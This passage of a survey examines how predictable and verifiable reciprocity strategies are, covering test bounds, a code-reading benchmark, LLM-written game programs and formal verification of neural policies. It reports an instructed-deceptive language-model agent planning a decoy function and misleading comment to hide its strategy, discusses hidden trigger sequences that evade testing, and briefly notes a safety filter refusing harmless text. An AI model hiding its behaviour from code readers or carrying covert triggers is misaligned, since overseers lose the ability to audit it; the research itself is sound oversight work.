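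Small changes in training can also produce a very different rule. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but settled on generous versions of tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgive a defection, when their rates varied. Someone who knew the game and the reward but not the learning rates could have predicted the opposite outcome.

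### Why a trained network is hard to read

Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible histories. A policy that remembers ten rounds has to specify a response to each history. Reading these responses at one per second would take about 12 days. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) uses this example to justify a simpler design in which three numbers describe each agent: its initial willingness to cooperate, how quickly it adapts, and how strongly it reacts to its partner.

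A trained network is opaque because it has no known short description. Tit-for-tat also has a response to each of the million histories, but one sentence specifies them all, so the number of histories doesn't by itself make a policy illegible. Anyone with the network's weights can calculate its response to a given history, but the result may reveal nothing about its response to another. Even in Harper and colleagues' smallest networks, which have five hidden nodes and fewer than a hundred weights, no weight corresponds to an instruction such as "retaliate once".

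A computer can check a million histories quickly, and often needs to check far fewer. If the policy never randomises and every move is carried out as chosen, the partner's moves determine the agent's, which leaves only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ histories after ten rounds. Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic for short games, but infeasible for a policy that remembers a whole 200-round match, because the number of possible partner histories has 61 digits. In Eccles and colleagues' version of Coins, even a single frame can show any of tens of trillions of arrangements of players and coins.

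Some policies also adapt to their partner during a game. Weis and colleagues describe their agents as effectively running a learning algorithm within each episode, though the agents' weights stay fixed. An inspector then has to understand both how the agent learns about its partner and how it responds.

### What a run of clean tests can establish

When an overseer can't test every history, it can test a sample. Suppose a policy wrongly defects in a fraction $p$ of games. The chance that $n$ independent test games all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

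$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean games, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean games. The overseer has to count whole games, not rounds, because the rounds within a game affect each other and so are not independent tests.

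The great advantage of this calculation is that it requires no understanding of the network. But it applies only if the test games come from the same mix of situations as real use, and a partner with its own interests can choose the situation. Suppose a policy cooperates normally but lets itself be exploited after one particular sequence of 12 partner moves. A partner choosing moves at random produces that sequence in one game out of 4,096. About 48% of the time, 3,000 random tests would miss it, and the overseer would correctly conclude that the failure rate against random partners was below 0.1%. But a partner that knew the sequence could trigger the failure in every game.

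The limit also applies only to the policy the overseer tested. If a Reciprocator keeps learning after the tests, it may shift from cooperation to exploitation, and the earlier results would no longer describe it. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the agent then can't improve or adjust to new partners through further training.

Well-chosen tests reveal more than random ones. An overseer can insert a single defection into an otherwise cooperative game, repeat this at different points and with different partners, and measure how quickly the agent retaliates and forgives, which ordinary cooperative play doesn't show. This method still depends on the tester thinking of the right cases, and few testers would think to check for a handshake that nobody wrote down.

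### Is predictable play enough?

Supporters of learned rules can reply that a partner only needs to know what will happen if it cooperates or defects, and that it can learn this from an agent that responds quickly and consistently, without understanding the network. Eccles and colleagues interpret Axelrod's clarity to mean that an imitator has to respond within the same episode, or the innovator can't adapt. Their innovators learned to cooperate with the imitators without ever seeing the imitators' weights. By contrast, the strict agent in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments had a very simple written rule but punished partners who were trying to cooperate.

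Lin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between reading other players' policies and inferring them from behaviour. Their agent reached 99% of the full-cooperation payoff both when it estimated the policies from public behaviour and when it had access to the real ones, so access gave it no measurable advantage. But those policies were written norms that responded smoothly and consistently, and a trained network's policy might be harder to infer.

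Learning from play also takes time. In Coins, Zhou and colleagues' selfish learner needed about 32,000 steps, or at least 1,000 games, to adjust to a Reciprocator. A partner that meets an agent only once can't learn this way, and one with a lot at stake may not be able to tolerate the mistakes it would make while learning.

Even a completely consistent policy can look erratic to a partner who doesn't know what it responds to. Harper and colleagues' 64-row table determines every move without randomness. But in an example tournament from Glynatsi and colleagues, it cooperated 84% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 48% of the time after its opponent alone had defected. A partner who tracked only the last round would see something close to a coin toss in the second case.

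Playing with a learned policy can therefore make it legible enough for a partner if the game is long, the stakes are small, the policy is frozen, and its responses depend on things the partner notices. Play is much less adequate for an overseer, who is responsible for situations that haven't happened yet. As a compromise, Eccles and colleagues suggest letting a network learn what to reciprocate but having the agent respond by switching between distinct policies. The partner would get a clearer signal, but the overseer would still have to find out what the network classifies as nice.

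## How well can readers predict behaviour from code or a description?

Legibility depends on the reader as well as the rule. Researchers can measure it by giving a reader an agent's code or a description of it, asking what the agent will do, and comparing the answer with what the agent does. So far the readers have been other programs, language models and people.

### Programs that read programs

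In 2013, members of an internet forum held a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Each of the 21 entries played one round against every other and had ten seconds to choose a move. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Glass treats this as a sign of how badly code analysis failed.

The ranking depended a lot on luck, though. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When one forum member replayed the tournament 100 times, the original winner fell to third place. In the original run, the new winner had defected against every program except those three cooperators. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program simulating it might run out of time. The new runner-up had defected in every game of the original run, although its author had expected a lot of mutual cooperation.

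The replay therefore shows that the random players were not the best, but it doesn't show that code analysis worked. One entry searched its opponents' code for keywords. It cooperated if the code contained the word "quine" (a program that prints its own text) or if it contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". A program that always defected passed the second test.

These readers were small programs written by hobbyists, so we can infer little from them about what a better reader could do. A 2014 successor used a repeated game and let programs safely simulate their opponents instead of reading their raw code. Programs did well if they used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if so.

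### Language models as readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built SPARC, a benchmark that tests how well language models understand strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It contains 239 programs from a public library, averaging 76 lines. The model reads a program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

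A strategy's name can reveal its behaviour, so they also tested two altered versions of the code. In the masked version they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which usually identify the strategy. In the scrambled version they replaced every name in the program with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
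| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few points without any names, so they were mostly following the logic rather than recognising famous strategies. Reasoning step by step made a much larger difference. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are best treated as a minimum.

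Models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that make random choices, partly because even a reader who understands such a program perfectly can't always predict what it will do. For example, a program that defects with a 5% chance in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$), so a reader who predicts either outcome will often be wrong. It would be fairer to ask how likely the program is to defect.

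The bigger limitation is that SPARC tests only niceness. The correct answer is "yes" for tit-for-tat, grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and a program that starts defecting in round 11. A model could therefore score 100% on SPARC without being able to predict how any of these programs responds to a defection.

Anyone with the code can also answer SPARC's question by running the program for ten rounds, without reading it. Reading is most useful for questions that a few test runs can't answer, such as whether some rare sequence of moves makes the program hostile.

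### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Two agents, both running the open-weight model Kimi K2, played ten matches of either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or Coins. Before each match, each agent read its opponent's program from the previous match, wrote a plan in English and turned the plan into Python. The finished program could also inspect the opponent's current code during play.

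The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead their opponents wherever it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation but didn't score substantially more than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs, and by its labels only the deceptive agents used feints often. But GPT-4o was given each agent's private plan, which the opponents didn't have, so its labels don't show that an opponent could have spotted a feint from the code.

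In a match of Coins, one deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always moved greedily towards a coin. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and pick the best move. To hide this strategy in its code, it planned to include a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move" that would never make the real decision, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

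The program it submitted contained neither the decoy nor the comment. A reader can see from the code that a loop of about ten lines tries each move, works out the opponent's reply and keeps the move with the best score. The code was a better guide to the agent's behaviour than the plan, but only the plan revealed that the agent meant to deceive, so an overseer would want to read both.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, since GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The language model read the opponent's code between matches, then wrote a program that relied on the history of play.

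In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and easier to read from match to match, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. But in Coins they mostly got more complicated, because they had to account for positions, distances and the opponent's route. This supports the critics of engineered rules, who doubt that readable rules scale to richer games.

A further experiment tested whether programs could recognise each other without being identical. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar to its own. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. However, the prompt had suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, and two tit-for-tat players would also keep cooperating, so the results don't show whether the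 programs were responding to each other's code or to each other's earlier moves.

### Learned search, readable product

A program written by a language model has features of both engineered and learned rules. The model, rather than a designer, chooses the program's condition and response, using an ability to search for strategies that it gained in training. But the resulting strategy is ordinary code that a partner can read, run and test, rather than being encoded in a network's parameters. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that this makes such agents easier for regulators and security teams to audit, although they didn't try to verify any of the programs formally.

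This advantage lasts only until the model writes a new program. Someone who has read the program for one match can predict the agent's behaviour in that match, but predicting the next program requires predicting the model, which is still a neural network. An overseer could limit the problem by requiring approval for each new version, though this would slow the agent's adaptation to its partner.

The code may also differ from the English plan. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had models describe a strategy in prose and then translate it into Python, and it kept programs with faulty logic as long as they ran. *Not a Monolith* (2026) changed this kind of procedure by using a single fixed model to translate all the prose. Otherwise, a difference between two models might reflect their coding ability rather than their approach to cooperation. A partner who has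 to choose between the two texts should read the code, because it determines the moves.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* turns this approach into a training method. The two agents take turns, and on each turn a language model (o4-mini in the experiments) does the following:

1. Read the other agent's current program and write a program in reply.
2. Run the new program, and collect any error messages and a record of the games it played.
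3. Turn these into written criticism, use it to revise the model's instructions, and try again.

The agents found the best outcome almost immediately in three small coordination games. They did less well in a grid game where two agents have to collect food together. Some of their programs didn't run, and average performance varied widely and fell towards the end, so the method keeps the best pair of programs it has found.

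In all these games, both agents want the same outcome, so neither has a reason to defect or write misleading code. The experiments therefore test coordination, not reciprocity. The finished programs also don't take the other agent's code as an input. The model adapts to that code while writing its program, so a reader who sees only the program would not learn the most important thing about a reciprocity rule, which is how the agent would have responded to a different partner.

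### Rules in plain language

Glass argues that players might as well submit a description of their strategy instead of code, because an entrant could now write a program that uses a language model to analyse the opponent's code and acts on the summary. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other player's document and either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including its own copy.

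Glass calls a strategy legible to a class of readers if they "classify it as the strategy's behavior warrants". Under this definition, legibility depends on both the document and its readers, and it comes in degrees.

Being misread is expensive in this game. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, because a player values an amount $v$ at $\ln(1+v)$. Taking everything is worth $\ln 61 \approx 4.11$ and half is worth $\ln 31 \approx 3.43$. A dictator who shares by mistake therefore loses about 0.68, while a recipient whom the dictator wrongly refuses loses 3.43. The ratio is

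$$\frac{\ln 31}{\ln 61 - \ln 31} \approx 5.07.$$

A strategy is no worse off if it shares by mistake with five others and gains one more share in return, so it benefits more from being easy to understand than from judging others accurately. The factor of five depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. If every unit were worth the same, sharing once by mistake would be as harmful as missing one share from another strategy.

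Nine strategies played the main tournament, with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | The recipient is cooperative, but not towards exploiters | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | The recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
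| **Anti-exploiter** | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | The recipient's choice depends in a non-trivial way on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 |

Glass then had two other models judge the same 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%. A safety filter refused eight of Fable's rounds, all involving Chivalry's harmless document, so another model judged those. The agreement rates are slightly inflated because 18 of the decisions involve Generous and Selfish, which need no interpretation. On the other 63, the two new judges disagreed with each other five times, or about 8%.

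All five disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy is too generous to exploiters. In one, two of the three judges thought Chivalry should not share with the conditional cooperator. If Chivalry had shared, the conditional cooperator would have gained 3.43 points and won the tournament.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their reading is accurate, because the judge's reading determines the move and there is no separate behaviour to check it against. When Mirror meets its own copy, each shares if the other would, so the text is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. The judge chooses sharing, which Glass defends as what whoever wrote such a strategy probably intended. A judge with less charitable assumptions could choose taking based on the same text.

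The documents were also unusually easy to read. All nine total roughly 500 words, and their authors could not write one thing and do another. Outside the game, as Glass acknowledges, a reader has to investigate a system that may be trying to look good under investigation.

### People as readers

There is less evidence on people, and much of it concerns how they treat machines in general. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 90 experiments, found that people act more selfishly and more rationally with computer players than with other people, and can often exploit the computer players. A selfish and rational person should cooperate with a reciprocator, provided they work out that cooperating benefits them.

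Explaining a rule to readers doesn't guarantee that they will predict its behaviour correctly. People whom Duffy and colleagues told about grim trigger still made many mistakes when playing against it. In an earlier version of the study, those with higher test scores responded more strongly to the chance that the game would continue, which determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. An explanation may therefore help people most if they can already reason through its consequences.

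People can also pick up a fairly subtle rule by playing against it. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 41 West German adolescents each played three 100-round games against a computer that copied their last move with a certain probability. The rule had two versions, which called for different replies, and the players' cooperation differed between them as expected of rational players.

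Talking to a machine can make people much more cooperative even if the conversation doesn't reveal the machine's rule. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When they could chat, people tended to reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the model.

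Their trust was mostly justified, because the model opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. But they could not verify this by chatting with it. A model that talked in the same friendly way and then defected might have won the same trust, and people who cooperate unconditionally would be slow to punish it. The experiment shows that a machine's messages change what people do, but it does not show that the messages help people predict the machine.

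### Is short code easier to predict than play?

Readers can usually predict what a short program without random choices will do from its code. The code shows how the program responds to a defection before anyone has defected, and readers can also run it against any partner they like, at no risk. SPARC comes closest to measuring this advantage over watching play, but it has no comparison group that saw recordings instead of code.

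Reading code can be more informative than watching play, even when the program makes random choices. Suppose an agent copies its partner's last move with probability $r$ and otherwise does the opposite. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who always cooperates averages $3r$ points per round in a long game, and one who alternates between cooperation and defection averages $(4+r)/2$. Always cooperating is the partner's best reply only if $r$ is at least 0.8.

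A partner therefore wants to know whether $r$ is, say, 0.85 or 0.75. Working this out from play takes about 170 rounds for a 5% risk of error either way, but a partner with the code can read the value directly. Neither method lets the partner predict each move. SPARC requires such predictions, which is partly why models score worse on these programs.

Even short code can be hard to predict when its behaviour depends on something the code doesn't contain, such as the result of a proof search or a trained network's estimate. A reader can follow every line and still predict the wrong move, as Critch and colleagues did with their own program. In such cases, the reader may learn more from a few games against the agent than from its code.

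## What can formal verification prove about a neural reciprocator?

Researchers use formal verification to try to prove a statement about every game an agent could play, not just the games it played in testing. This includes games against partners that no tester thought of. A computer can check only an exact statement, so someone first has to translate "nice", "provocable" and "forgiving" into logic.

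### Reciprocity in temporal logic

The usual language for this is linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The formula $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ holds in the next round, $\bigcirc^k p$ that it holds $k$ rounds from now, $\Box p$ that it holds now and in every later round, and $\Diamond p$ that it holds now or in some later round. The formula $p\ \mathcal{R}\ q$, read "$p$ releases $q$", means that $q$ holds up to and including the first round in which $p$ holds, or forever if $p$ never does.

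Let $c_A$ and $d_A$ mean that the agent cooperates or defects in the current round, and $c_P$ and $d_P$ that the partner does. Axelrod's three properties can then take this form:

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Nice** | $d_P\ \mathcal{R}\ c_A$ | The agent cooperates up to and including the round in which the partner first defects |
| **Provocable within $k$ rounds** | $\Box(d_P \rightarrow (\bigcirc d_A \vee \dots \vee \bigcirc^k d_A))$ | Whenever the partner defects, the agent defects at least once in the next $k$ rounds |
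| **Forgiving after $m$ rounds** | $\Box((c_P \wedge \dots \wedge \bigcirc^{m-1} c_P) \rightarrow \bigcirc^m c_A)$ | Whenever the partner cooperates $m$ times in a row, the agent cooperates in the next round |

None of these formulas is enough alone. An agent that always defects is provocable by this definition, and one that always cooperates is both nice and forgiving. But an agent that is both nice and provocable has to respond to its partner, because it never defects against a steady cooperator and defects at some point against any other partner. Adding forgiveness rules out grim trigger.

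The formulas can also exclude rules a designer might want. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it never defects against a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation. It therefore fails the second formula for every $k$.

Some important properties of a reciprocity rule concern payoffs as well as moves. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a "partner" as a nice strategy that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. To check this property, a verifier has to compare what the other player would earn from different strategies, which the three formulas don't do.

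### Checking tit-for-tat by hand

Tit-for-tat needs to remember only one round, which leaves four possible histories. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, describe how to shrink such a list by merging histories that lead to the same future whatever the partner does next. For tit-for-tat, this leaves a two-state machine that cooperates in state 0 and defects in state 1. It starts in state 0, then moves to state 0 whenever the partner cooperates and to state 1 whenever the partner defects.

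The machine has four arrows, two leaving each state, and they are all a reader has to check:

- **Nice:** the agent starts in state 0, and every arrow from there to state 1 requires the partner to defect.
- **Provocable with $k = 1$:** from either state, a defection by the partner leads to state 1, where the agent defects.
- **Forgiving with $m = 1$:** from either state, cooperation by the partner leads to state 0, where the agent cooperates.

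This proves all three properties for every partner and for games of any length. A program called a model checker does the same for machines with millions of states.

A similar check on payoffs can show whether a partner could outscore the agent in the long run. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* draws a graph of all recent histories, with two arrows from each, one for the partner cooperating and one for it defecting. Each round counts as −1 if only the partner defected, +1 if only the agent did, and 0 otherwise. If no loop in the graph has a negative total, no partner can outscore the agent in the long run. Tit-for-tat passes because, after a partner exploits it, it defects until the partner cooperates, and the +1 from that round cancels the earlier −1. An unconditional cooperator fails because a partner can exploit it in every round.

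The supercomputer search described earlier applied such checks to whole groups of rules at once. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that about 7 trillion rules, or one in 2.6 million, qualified. This is the closest researchers have come to formally verifying reciprocity, and it covers only rules that fit in a finite table. No study has yet verified reciprocity in a neural network.

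Even with finite rules, a proof covers only the behavior included in the state machine. In a three-player game, Murase and Baek reduced a group of rules with 64 histories each to machines with 6 to 8 states. But those machines leave out what a player does after its own accidental moves, and including that took 11 to 15 states. A proof about one of the smaller machines therefore applies only if the player never makes an accidental move.

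### When the state is a network's memory

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. These numbers are its memory, and they replace the two states of tit-for-tat. Suppose a very small network has just one such number, $h$, and updates it before each move by

$$h_t = \max(0,\ 0.1\,h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. The memory starts at 0, and the agent defects if $h$ is above 0.5.

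Nobody could list this network's states as they could for tit-for-tat. One defection followed by cooperation leaves a memory of 0.1, two leave 0.11, three leave 0.111, and so on without end. But a verifier can group the values into two ranges and calculate where each range goes:

| Memory before | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 0.12** | 0 to 0.012 | 1 to 1.012 |
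| **1 to 1.12** | 0.1 to 0.112 | 1.1 to 1.112 |

Every result lies inside one of the two original ranges, so the memory never leaves them. The agent cooperates throughout the lower range and defects throughout the upper one. The ranges therefore act like the two states of tit-for-tat, and four calculations prove that the network plays tit-for-tat forever.

A small change to the network can alter its rule. If the weight is 0.6 instead of 0.1, old defections fade more slowly. A partner who has defected at least six times in a row must then cooperate four times before the agent cooperates again. The network is still nice and provocable, but it is forgiving only with $m = 4$. A verifier could find this value exactly. A tester who tried only single defections would wrongly conclude that two rounds of cooperation are always enough.

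Real policies are harder to verify because their memory may consist of dozens of interacting numbers, and nobody knows in advance which ranges to choose. They also respond to positions and other observations, so the verifier has to model the game as well as the network.

### The main methods

Constraint solving turns the network and the negation of the desired property into a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then looks for a case that satisfies them all. Any such case is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. Many networks are built from units that output $\max(0, x)$, so each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, everything else is linear. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and every extra step of play adds another copy of the network.

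Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that even checking a single decision this way is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every such problem, but solvers often handle particular networks quickly.

Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every later number, as in the table above. The ranges always contain the true values but may also contain impossible ones, so the method can prove a property but often can't disprove one.

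Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example of a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and updates its memory by

$$z_t = \max(0,\ y_1 - y_2 + z_{t-1}),$$

where $y_1 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Suppose that $z$ is a grudge, starting at 0, and that the agent retaliates if it passes 2. Simple bound propagation finds that $y_1$ is at most 1 and $y_2$ is at least 0, so it lets the grudge grow by 1 at each step. By the third step the upper limit is 3, and the method can't rule out retaliation. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the same inputs, and $y_1$ is never larger than $y_2$, so the grudge always stays at 0. Constraint solving keeps track of this connection and proves that the agent never retaliates.

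Model checking explores a system's possible states and transitions to test whether the system satisfies a temporal formula. It works directly on finite machines, but for a neural policy the verifier has to build a finite approximation, or follow the network for a limited number of steps and pass the resulting constraints to a solver. It also needs state labels for the formula to refer to, such as "the partner defected".

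### What the tools handle well

Marzari and colleagues consider checks on single decisions the most mature kind of verification. In their example, a robot faces an obstacle, and the verifier proves that the robot will not choose "forward" for any sensor reading close to the true one. An equivalent check on a reciprocator could prove that it doesn't cooperate immediately after a particular defection. The proof would cover every defection if the network's only input is the partner's last move, but not if the network also remembers earlier rounds.

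Some newer tools map the whole region of inputs in which a policy misbehaves. For a reciprocator, such a map would show an overseer the inputs on which it fails to retaliate. Marzari and colleagues report that one exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region for a collision-avoidance task, while a sampling method covered about 90% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Their list of unsolved problems includes most of what a learned reciprocator needs: memory, interaction between several agents, and rare events in long games. It also includes Transformers, the networks behind most language models, whose attention mechanism doesn't fit the on–off description that many solvers rely on. Even when a proof covers every step, the small deviations it allows at each one can add up to a failure over a long game.

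Their definition for multi-agent systems also covers only teams with a shared goal, but reciprocity matters most when interests conflict. They note that verification then becomes a different problem, because it has to account for strategic opponents.

### Proofs about agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues developed a method for verifying policies with memory in environments that can behave unpredictably. It can check temporal formulas over a fixed number of steps and some with no time limit. A partner who is free to make any move could be treated as part of the environment, though they didn't test this.

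They proved that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right answer eventually. One example is "In a 50-round match, does the agent always retaliate within three rounds?" Without a limit on the number of steps, such questions are undecidable in general. Recurrent networks with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program, so Rice's theorem, which limits what can be decided about programs, applies to them too.

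This doesn't rule out proofs that cover unlimited time for particular networks. The two ranges in the earlier example are an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system can never leave. If a property holds throughout the set, it holds forever. Hosseini and colleagues search for such sets automatically. To disprove that something eventually happens, they look for a "lasso", a path that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring. Grim trigger has a lasso because once it is defecting, it stays in the same state even if its partner cooperates, so it never cooperates again.

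They tested the method on small control tasks, limiting each check to 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory.

| Task | Recurrent part of the policy | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cart Pole** | Two layers of 16 units | Does the pole always stay balanced? | 5–12 seconds |
| **Cart Pole** | One layer of 32 units | Does the pole always stay balanced? | 41 seconds to over the limit |
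| **Pendulum** | One layer of 20 units | Does the pendulum ever reach the top? | 36 minutes to 1.9 hours |
| **Lunar Lander** | Two layers of 32 units | Is the craft nearly upright at step 10? | 7–9 minutes |

An unlimited proof can take seconds, as it did for the first Cart Pole policy. The second policy has as many units in total but was much harder to verify, so difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. On Lunar Lander, an earlier method needed 23–37 minutes for the same ten steps, and the method before that ran out of time after five.

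Hosseini and colleagues also verified teams of two and four agents that had to reach landmarks without colliding. Each policy had two recurrent layers of eight units. The checks covered up to nine steps, and verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

These results are encouraging for small reciprocators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the game is simple and every move has a label, but much less so for Coins, where a game can last 500 steps. Ten steps might cover one theft and the start of the response, but would not show whether the agent eventually forgives. None of the tasks included a partner who could gain by exploiting the agent.

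### Estimating how often a policy fails

A verifier can estimate how common a failure is instead of proving that it is impossible. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for policies with memory. They fix a situation, such as a robot next to an obstacle, and estimate what proportion of the policy's possible memories at that point would lead to a bad move. For a reciprocator, the situation could be that the partner has just defected, and the bad move would be to keep cooperating.

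The difficulty is knowing which memories are possible. Most combinations of numbers in the hidden state never arise from any real history. Marzari and Marchesini's method has three steps:

1. During training, record which hidden states occur in each situation, and train a classifier to recognise possible ones.
2. Choose hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
3. Run the policy from each of these and count the bad moves.

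The method then calculates a margin of error that allows for the random sampling and the classifier's measured mistakes. On a four-by-four navigation grid, it estimated in 0.03 seconds that 1.42% of possible memories led to a collision. An exhaustive calculation gave 1.44% but took 223 seconds. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the apparent failures came from memories that the policy would never have.

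On an eight-by-eight grid, about 13% of possible memories led to a collision, a weakness that the policies' average scores did not show. On the largest grid, the exhaustive calculation didn't finish within 45 minutes. The new method gave an estimate of 0.79% in 0.02 seconds, but its margin of error was 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. The method also worked for pairs of agents with up to 32 units of memory each, but only on a task with a shared goal.

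This approach is poorly suited to rare failures, since halving the margin takes four times as many samples. To reduce the sampling part of the margin to 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, a verifier must sample about 2.6 million possible memories. Even then, the result does not prove that the policy never fails, and it has much the same weakness as the test-based bounds described earlier.

The classifier learns which memories are possible from games played during training, but a partner with its own interests could behave in a new way and give the agent a memory that the classifier would reject. The verifier would then leave out the cases that the partner was trying to exploit. The percentages also count each possible memory equally, however often it occurs, so 13% is not the chance of a collision in a typical game.

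### Verifying a simpler copy

Another option is to verify a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried this with simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a grid. They proceeded as follows:

1. Record 100,000 decisions by the trained networks.
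2. Train a decision tree for each drone to make the same choices.
3. Translate the trees into a finite model that includes chance events.
4. Use the model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the drones are to collide, reach their targets and so on.

The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new cases. With five drones, the model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements, and the whole check took 52 minutes. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

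Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated games to see whether the trees' results carried over. The trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety figures they compared. The gap was larger for finding all the targets (43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks) and for capturing a target together (82.4% and 86.1%).

The trees could be verified, but they weren't easy to read. Each had about 1,800 decision points, although an auditor could extract a short section that dealt with collisions. The trees also depended on human design. When they received only the drones' raw observations, they matched the networks just 78.2% of the time. The improvement beyond that came from inputs the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

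### What the other 2.1% could hide

At an agreement rate of 97.9%, a drone and its tree would disagree about four times in a full 200-step game. If the disagreements were spread at random, only about 1.4% of such games would have none ($0.979^{200} \approx 0.014$).

Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on how much this could matter. If $\hat p$ is the tree's chance of a failure, $\varepsilon$ the rate of disagreement and $H$ the number of steps, the network's chance of failure is at most

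$$\hat p + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2.$$

This gives no information, as they acknowledge, because no probability can exceed 1. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point over 200 steps, the tree would have to agree with the network 99.995% of the time.

The actual difference in safety was small because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when a collision was close, while about 68% occurred when several other drones were nearby. Disagreements might matter more for a reciprocator, because its most important moves can be rare. Suppose a network betrays its partner in one situation, which makes up 1% of the recorded decisions, and cooperates in all others. A tree that always cooperates would agree with the network on 99% of those decisions. A model checker could then correctly prove that the tree is nice, although the network is not.

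If a network plays tit-for-tat with a partner who defects in 2% of rounds, a decision tree that always cooperates matches it 98% of the time but never retaliates. A better test would use partners that defect at many different points and separately report agreement in the rounds that follow each defection. That would catch this error, but the result would still depend on which defections the tester included. More generally, a trained network can contain behaviour that inspection does not reveal.

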